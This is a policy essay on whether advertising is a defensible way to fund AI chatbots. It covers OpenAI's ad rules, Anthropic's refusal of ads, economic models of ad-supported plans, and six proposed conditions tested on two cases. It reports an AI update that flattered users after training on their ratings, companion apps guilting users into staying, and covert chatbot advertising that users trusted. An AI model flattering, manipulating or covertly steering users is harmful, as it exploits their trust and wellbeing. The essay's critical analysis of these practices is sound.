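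In some cases, even a person would find it hard to tell whether an ad could harm a user. OpenAI lets some health companies advertise as long as their ads are kept away from sensitive conversations. One measurement firm found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through search advertising. Most people who ask for a low-calorie dinner would hardly notice an ad for a diet programme, but someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask for the same dinner without mentioning the disorder.

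There is no public estimate of how much of OpenAI's ad revenue comes from people in such situations. If the filters work as described, the share should be small, and the company has already given up most of that revenue. The risk is that a company that needed to increase its ad revenue quickly could do so by narrowing its definition of "sensitive", since businesses sell remedies for debt, illness and loneliness.

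### Does the company gain if people can't stop talking?

OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent. But a chatbot can become more habit-forming without anyone intending it, as OpenAI found in April 2025, before it sold ads. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation, says the company had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded the chatbot for pleasing people, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

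Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, show what can happen when a company depends on people coming back. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how six popular ones responded when users said goodbye (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). About four times in ten, the app tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had something to show them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would give up the app, so they may not be profitable in the long run.

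The same behaviour wouldn't necessarily be profitable for ChatGPT, which isn't a companion app. With ad revenue of $3 billion a year and 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI earns about $2.50 a year from ads for each user, or 21 cents a month. Facebook was earning $3.18 a month per user in 2022. Answering a message also costs much more than showing another post in a feed. Suppose each ad earns 2 cents on average and one answer in ten carries an ad, so the average answer earns 0.2 cents. OpenAI would then profit from extra messages if an answer cost 0.1 cents to produce, but lose money on them if it cost 0.5 cents.

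These figures are invented, but they show that the incentive can reverse as costs fall and ads become more valuable. The ban on ads near mental health conversations should also weaken any incentive to encourage excessive use. A lonely person who talks to ChatGPT about their loneliness until three in the morning shouldn't see ads during that conversation, although the habit may bring them back the next day to ask about holidays, when ads could appear. OpenAI's ad revenue probably doesn't depend on excessive use now, but it could in the future.

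The most serious allegations against ChatGPT have little to do with ads. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They say the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

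The courts haven't decided whether the allegations are true. Even if they are, OpenAI's ad business doesn't depend on those harms, since the company tries to keep ads away from children and from conversations about mental health. If OpenAI's desire to make ChatGPT popular contributed to the harms, the company had that desire before it ran ads and would still have it without them.

Subscriptions can reward heavy use too. A subscriber who chats all night costs the company more than one who asks two questions a week, but is much less likely to cancel. Many companion apps sell subscriptions, and they still make users feel guilty about leaving. Heavy use can also lead to sales more directly. When someone on ChatGPT's free plan has opted out of ads and runs out of messages, the chatbot may offer them a choice between paying for a subscription and turning the ads back on. Dropping ads would therefore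 remove only one of a company's reasons to encourage dependence.

### Why Anthropic refuses ads and OpenAI trusts its rules

*Claude is a space to think* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude free of ads. Anthropic argued that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and that many of Claude's conversations are sensitive or deeply personal. Its main argument was that ads change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no ads can simply consider possible causes, such as stress or bad habits, while one that earns money from ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thought that even separate, labelled ads would give a company a reason to make people use its chatbot longer and more often, when the most helpful conversation might be short. It added that advertising tends to expand once a company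 has built it into its revenue targets.

OpenAI thinks it can avoid this by setting the rules first. It wrote in January that building its ad system on the five principles "from the ground up" would align its incentives with what people want from ChatGPT. The company depends on users' trust and earns most of its money from subscriptions and businesses, so it would be foolish to ruin the product for ads. In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

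Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and it has used the refusal in a marketing campaign. OpenAI has to pay to serve hundreds of millions of free users and has told investors to expect $100 billion from ads by 2030. A target that large is the kind of pressure Anthropic described. But Anthropic's worry about engagement also applies to its own subscriptions. It also acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

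OpenAI's argument from trust is much stronger for harms that users can see than for harms they can't. If ChatGPT covered its answers with banners, people would complain or switch to a rival, and OpenAI would lose money. But participants in a study by Tang and colleagues trusted a chatbot that was secretly advertising to them, and thought it more helpful than one that wasn't. If ChatGPT's answers favoured sponsors as discreetly, OpenAI's measures of consumer trust might not fall at all.

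## What conditions would make such funding defensible for AI?

Users' trust alone doesn't show that ads are an acceptable way to pay for a chatbot. If a source of money harms some users, a company that defends it by pointing to wider access should be able to meet six conditions:

1. The service could survive without the harm.
2. No less harmful source of money would provide similar access.
3. The access meets a serious need.
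4. The people who bear the cost are not worse off than the people who gain.
5. Users can refuse without losing the service.
6. Outsiders can verify the other five.

### Could the service survive without the harm?

One condition is that the company can cover its costs without the revenue it makes from harming users. A company that needs this revenue is using their harm as a means, and it has a financial reason to resist every safeguard. A chatbot company could test whether it meets this condition by withholding suspect ads, such as those for loans, from a small random group of users to estimate the revenue they bring in. Facebook already does this with all ads. If the company could lose the revenue from the suspect ads across all users and still cover its costs, it meets the condition. It then has to drop those ads, because it can no longer say that anyone's access depends on them.

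This is harder to apply to a company such as OpenAI, which expected to lose money in 2026 and relies on investors. The answer then depends on whether its investors would keep funding it if its loss grew by the amount of the harmful revenue.

A company could also screen out some harmful ads when it sells the space. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose an auction for ads that appear inside a chatbot's answers. The ads compete with ordinary sources, such as a Wikipedia page, and an advertiser can take part only if:

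v ≥ f / q

Here, v is what a click is worth to the advertiser, q is how relevant the ad is to the question, and f reflects the value of the ordinary source. Suppose f is 0.6 for a question about mountain walks. A boot maker whose ad has a relevance of 0.3 must value a click at $2 or more, and a casino whose ad has a relevance of 0.02 must value one at $30 or more. In experiments, this auction earned more per ad than an earlier design that built answers only from ads, and its answers stayed closer to what the chatbot would have written without ads.

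Protecting answers therefore needn't reduce revenue, at least compared with a design that forces ads into them. But the screen does little for vulnerable users. An ad from a casino that expects to make $40 from each click could still pass, because the formula includes the casino's gain but not the gambler's loss.

Payday lending raises an objection to this condition. In Allcott and colleagues' model, banning payday loans made borrowers worse off, so closing every lender that depends on unwanted borrowing might hurt borrowers. This objection is serious when a service is valuable and nobody else would offer it, but less so for chatbots, since several companies offer them free.

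### Is there a less harmful way to pay?

If a company can provide the same access with less harm at a reasonable cost, it has no excuse for the extra harm. Checking this means estimating how many people each alternative would serve and whom it would hurt.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads, proposed an alternative to advertising in a New York Times essay. Hitzig doesn't think ads are unethical, but expects OpenAI's need for revenue to weaken its rules on them. Under the proposal, businesses that use AI for work people used to do, such as a property website that generates its listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. The US Federal Communications Commission already makes telecom carriers pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband affordable in rural areas and for poor households.

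The surcharge wouldn't have to be very large at present. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, including at most $3 billion from ads, so a 6.4% surcharge on the other $47 billion would raise as much as the ads do. The rate would be higher if individual subscribers were exempt. But a company that introduced the surcharge alone would lose business customers to its rivals, so the surcharge would probably require a law covering the whole industry.

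Cheaper subscriptions could replace ads without reducing access only if almost all users bought them. Ads earn OpenAI about $2.50 a year per weekly user, so it could drop the ads if everyone paid that much. If only one user in five paid, the price would have to be $12.50 a year, and the other four would lose access. Some of them would have the money but no bank card, and many would not bother to subscribe.

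A government could instead buy a national licence that let every resident use a chatbot without ads. For a country with 50 million users, replacing the average ad revenue would cost $125 million a year. The licence would probably cost more than that, because the company would also want to recover the cost of running the service. Taxpayers would pay, which is usually fairer than taking the money from whoever is easiest to persuade. But the governments of the poorest countries could afford the least, and any government that pays for a chatbot may want to influence what the chatbot says about that government. Vouchers that residents could spend with any provider would reduce that risk.

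Computing costs are also falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs half a cent today would cost about 0.04 cents in a year, so a free tier of today's quality would soon need very little funding. But people want the newest models, and companies tend to spend the savings on those.

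As answers get cheaper to produce, a company needs ads less but has more to gain from keeping people talking. Once an answer costs less than its ads bring in, extra messages become profitable.

A company can fairly object that somebody can always imagine a better source of money. OpenAI, for example, can't reasonably be blamed for not collecting a tax that only Congress can impose. A company should be held responsible for how it chooses among the funding options it has, while lawmakers should be held responsible for the options they could create.

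### What would limits on ads and cheaper computing do?

A company that earns less from ads may respond by changing its prices or offering a worse free plan. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model these responses for a company with no competitors. It offers several plans and decides how good each one is, how many ads it carries and what it costs. Users differ only in how much they value quality. A user's benefit from a plan is:

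U = θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

Here, θ is how much the user values quality (from 0 to 1), q is the plan's quality, α is the amount of advertising (from 0 to 1), δ is the fraction of quality lost at the maximum amount of advertising, and T is the price. Ads could reduce quality by biasing the answers or by making people hold back details that the chatbot needs. Better plans cost more to run, but they also make ads more valuable, since a chatbot that understands what someone wants can match ads to it.

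If the company can sell only subscriptions, it gives half of all users nothing useful. It could serve them cheaply, but then some people on expensive plans would switch to the cheap one. Ad revenue can make up for that loss. In one of the examples, where ads destroy up to 60% of a plan's quality, the formulas give these results:

| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | What they get when the company can sell ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
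|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | No change |
| Next 42% | Maximum ads and a low price | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some ads and lower quality | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads, the same quality and a higher price | Worse off |

The top 15% lose even though they never see an ad. The middle plans have got worse, so people on the best plan have less reason to switch down, and the company can charge them more. The model supports the claim that ads widen access, but it also implies that they make subscribers worse off. The rich aren't necessarily paying for the poor, because a poor student may value quality more than a rich retiree does.

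Ji and colleagues then add a legal limit on ads. When the maximum amount of advertising would destroy 90% of a plan's quality, a limit set at 78% of that maximum gives users about 55% more total benefit than unlimited ads, and about 18% more than a ban. A moderate limit makes the cheap plans more useful while keeping some of the ad revenue that funds them. But this example assumes that ads do extreme damage. Whenever some users get nothing useful even with ads, as in the table, a slight limit makes users as a whole worse off.

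Cheaper computing harms nobody in the model. Quality rises or stays the same for every user, the number of ads falls or stays the same, and more people get plans without ads. The company's ad revenue can still grow, because ads in a better service are worth more. In one example, halving the cost of computing raised ad revenue by about 3.6%.

However, the lowest 25% still get nothing useful no matter how cheap computing becomes, because the company withholds service from them to protect its subscription prices. Competition might change that, since a rival could serve those people at a profit. The model also assumes that the company stays in business, and the only harm it includes is a less useful answer. It leaves out dependence and lost savings, so it can't show whether a limit on ads would prevent them.

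### Does the access meet a serious need?

Small pleasures for many people don't justify serious harm to a few, so anyone defending such funding has to show that some users would otherwise go without something important. A company could ask people what they would do without the service. A better test would be to give access to a random group of people who lack it and see whether their health, income or education improves.

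Popularity isn't enough to make ad funding defensible. Gizmodo cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 83% of respondents said they would keep using ChatGPT's free tier despite the ads. They may need it, or they may not mind ads much.

The American telecom fund meets this condition by helping rural areas and poor households instead of making everyone's calls cheaper. An AI company could similarly spend its most disputed revenue only on access in places with few doctors or teachers.

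But serious and trivial uses are hard to separate. The same person may ask a chatbot for a limerick on Monday and about chest pain on Tuesday, and nobody can predict the second question from the first. Estimating how many people would lose help they can't get elsewhere is more practical than judging each conversation.

### Who bears the cost?

The same loss is usually worse for someone who is already badly off. To check whose losses fund free access, a company could compare the people whose clicks and purchases bring in the most money with the people who would lose access without it. It could ask a sample of volunteers about their income and health, which would be less intrusive than investigating everyone.

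Lawmakers can also protect a vulnerable group directly by restricting how companies earn money from it. The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would bar chatbot companies from advertising to users they know are under 18 and from letting a financial connection with a seller affect what the chatbot recommends to those users. It would also require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to ban features that encourage compulsive use by minors, such as rewards for time spent, notifications, and unprompted messages from the chatbot.

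The Senate Commerce Committee passed the bill unanimously on August 5, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). It isn't yet law, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted that it and three related bills would clash with a package the House had already passed. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

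To protect vulnerable people, a company first has to find out who they are. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Daly (2026) objects that the bill would lead companies to collect more data. The bill applies when a company knows that a user is a minor or should know it from the circumstances, so a company that isn't sure has a reason to ask for proof of age. Finding out who is poor or lonely would be even more intrusive.

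Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, worries that strict rules will cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is a good objection to banning children from chatbots, but a weaker one to banning ads aimed at children, who could keep using the chatbot if other revenue paid for it.

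### Can users refuse?

Consent means little if people would lose a service they need by refusing. A company can check how free the choice is by showing some users both options with equal prominence and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

In November 2023, Meta made European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying for an ad-free version and accepting personalized ads, an arrangement known as "consent or pay". In April 2025, the European Commission found that this broke the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms. It fined Meta €200 million for failing to offer a service that used less personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert.

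By then Meta had added a free option with less personalized ads. BEUC (2026) complained that Meta showed this option later in the process and described it in unclear, non-neutral language. Meta made minor changes in June 2025, then agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data and sharing less. The European Commission (2025) called this the first choice of its kind on Meta's networks.

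The wider dispute continues. Newman (2025), in *EU privacy watchdogs to debate draft ‘consent or pay’ model guidelines*, reported that privacy groups and publishers were fighting over draft rules for all such services. On November 19, 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the EU's highest court, proposed barring companies from calling a service "free" if users must provide personal data for commercial use. Companies could still offer such deals without that label. The case concerns Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free". The Court of Justice of the EU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) explains that her opinion isn't binding and that the judges have yet to rule. If the court agrees with her, an AI company that uses people's conversations to choose ads may also have to stop calling its service free in Europe.

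How a company presents a choice can matter as much as the choice itself. *Explaining consented data* (Rijo, 2026) puts consent on consent-or-pay sites at 99.9%, but "real" consent at only 0.16–7%, depending on how people are asked. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) address a similar problem in the software that decides which posts people see. Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the one that uses a personal profile, and stop collecting data for that profile once someone refuses it.

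A company can reply that if users can refuse ads without giving anything up, everyone will refuse and nobody will pay for the service. That is fair, and OpenAI's compromise, which gives fewer free messages to people who turn off ads, is reasonable as long as the remaining messages cover what people seriously need. But market forces may not preserve even that option. In an extension of Ji and colleagues' model with three groups of users, once better service makes ads valuable enough, the company puts everyone on the same plan with maximum ads, and nobody can pay to avoid them.

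### Can outsiders check?

A company that profits from a practice shouldn't be the only judge of whether the practice does harm. For a chatbot, outside auditors would need to see the company's experiments and revenue records. They would also need a version of the model trained without regard to ad revenue for comparison.

Hitzig proposes two ways to limit a company's control. One is to give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over which conversations the company may use for ads, which policy changes count as important, and what the company tells users. German law already requires large companies to give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards. The other is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to serve them. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health data there and decide case by case whether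 researchers may use it. A trust could control access to old chats and saved memories, but it would be less useful for the current conversation, which the chatbot has to read to answer.

Gizmodo objects that Meta created an independent Oversight Board and then routinely ignored it, and Hitzig acknowledges criticism of that board. A board gives users little protection if the company can choose which decisions to obey, so the board's powers would probably have to come from law.

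Markey's bill would protect employees who report violations and let the FTC and state attorneys general take companies to court. The committee removed the part that let individuals sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Protecting whistleblowers helps when a company is hiding what it knows, but not when it has avoided finding out.

European regulators can go further, because the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their own risks and lets the European Commission judge the assessments. On December 3, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta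 can still reply, but if the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission opened that investigation in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. An AI company might replace its models several times before such a long investigation reached even a preliminary finding. Audits also create a privacy risk if they expose people's conversations. Regular checks on test conversations would be quicker and safer than investigating after harm has occurred, although they would miss some of what happens to real users.

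### Two cases

Labelled ads beneath a chatbot's answers give very different results from a companion app that earns most of its money from its most dependent users.

| Condition | Labelled ads beneath answers | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| The service could survive without the harm | Probably | No |
| No less harmful funding would do | Unclear | Probably not met |
| The access meets a serious need | For some users | For some users |
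| Those who pay are no worse off | Unknown | Probably not met |
| Users can refuse | Mostly | Barely |
| Outsiders can verify | Not yet | Only in part |

OpenAI could probably do without harmful ads, since ads for things like meal kits bring in money too. A surcharge on businesses might replace the ad revenue, but if the remaining ads do almost no harm, replacing them would achieve little. Some users have nobody else to ask about a legal or medical problem. The public doesn't know which users bring in most of the ad revenue.

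People on ChatGPT's free tier can refuse ads, but Go subscribers have to buy a more expensive plan to get rid of them. The clearest failure is that outsiders can't verify that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could fix this and keep its ads if it let auditors test its models and see how it trains them.

Suppose the companion app has 100,000 users. Five thousand of them depend on it heavily and pay an average of $40 a month for extra hours, or $200,000 in total. Another 20,000 pay $5 each, which adds $100,000, and the rest pay nothing. The app costs $220,000 a month to run. If the dependent users cut their spending to $5, revenue would fall to $125,000 and the app would close.

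Cheaper computing could change that. If computing made up half of the app's costs and became 13 times cheaper, the app would cost about $118,500 a month to run, which $125,000 in revenue would cover. The owner could then no longer claim that free users' access relied on the heavy spenders' money. To stop profiting from the heavy spenders' dependence, the owner would have to give up $175,000 a month.

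Even before costs fell, the owner could charge all 25,000 paying users a flat $8.80 a month. That would cover the $220,000 without charging more to people who can't stop, if few casual users left. The app may meet a serious need, since companionship matters a lot to isolated people. But the heaviest users are probably lonelier than the people whose free chats they pay for. They can refuse to fund those chats only by leaving, which is hard if the app makes them feel guilty for saying goodbye, as some real apps do. Researchers can test for such messages from outside, but they would need the company's records to find out how much of its revenue comes from dependent users.

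### Too strict, or not strict enough?

Some people will think these conditions are too strict. Someone with no doctor or tutor loses out every month that a company spends proving its ads harmless. If ads would bring useful advice to a million more people, a one-year review would delay their access by a million person-years in total. Newspapers also don't have to pass six tests before they print an ordinary product ad.

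A company can delay ads without delaying access. OpenAI offered a free tier for more than three years before it sold any ads, while investors and paying customers covered the cost. A small company without such backers has a stronger case for selling ads early. It could start with ads that seem unlikely to hurt anyone, such as ads for sofas, and be given a fixed period to produce evidence about the riskier ones. The more serious and likely the harm, the less reasonable it is to let the company earn money first and check for harm later.

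Others will think the conditions are too lenient, because they believe it is wrong to use harm as a means, however many people benefit. Both sides would reject a company that couldn't survive without harming its users, since it fails the first condition, but they would disagree about exceptions. For example, the only medical chatbot in a poor region might stay open because a few anxious people pay to consult it all night. On the weaker version of double effect, thousands of people's need for medical advice might justify keeping it open until someone found other funding. An absolutist would say that the company must stop taking the anxious users' money now, at least if the harm to them is grave.

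An absolutist can also object that a company can easily show that its service could survive without the harm, yet still not remove it. Meta didn't need scam ads from China to keep Facebook free, but it let them increase again. The objection is right, so a company should have to actually remove the harm.
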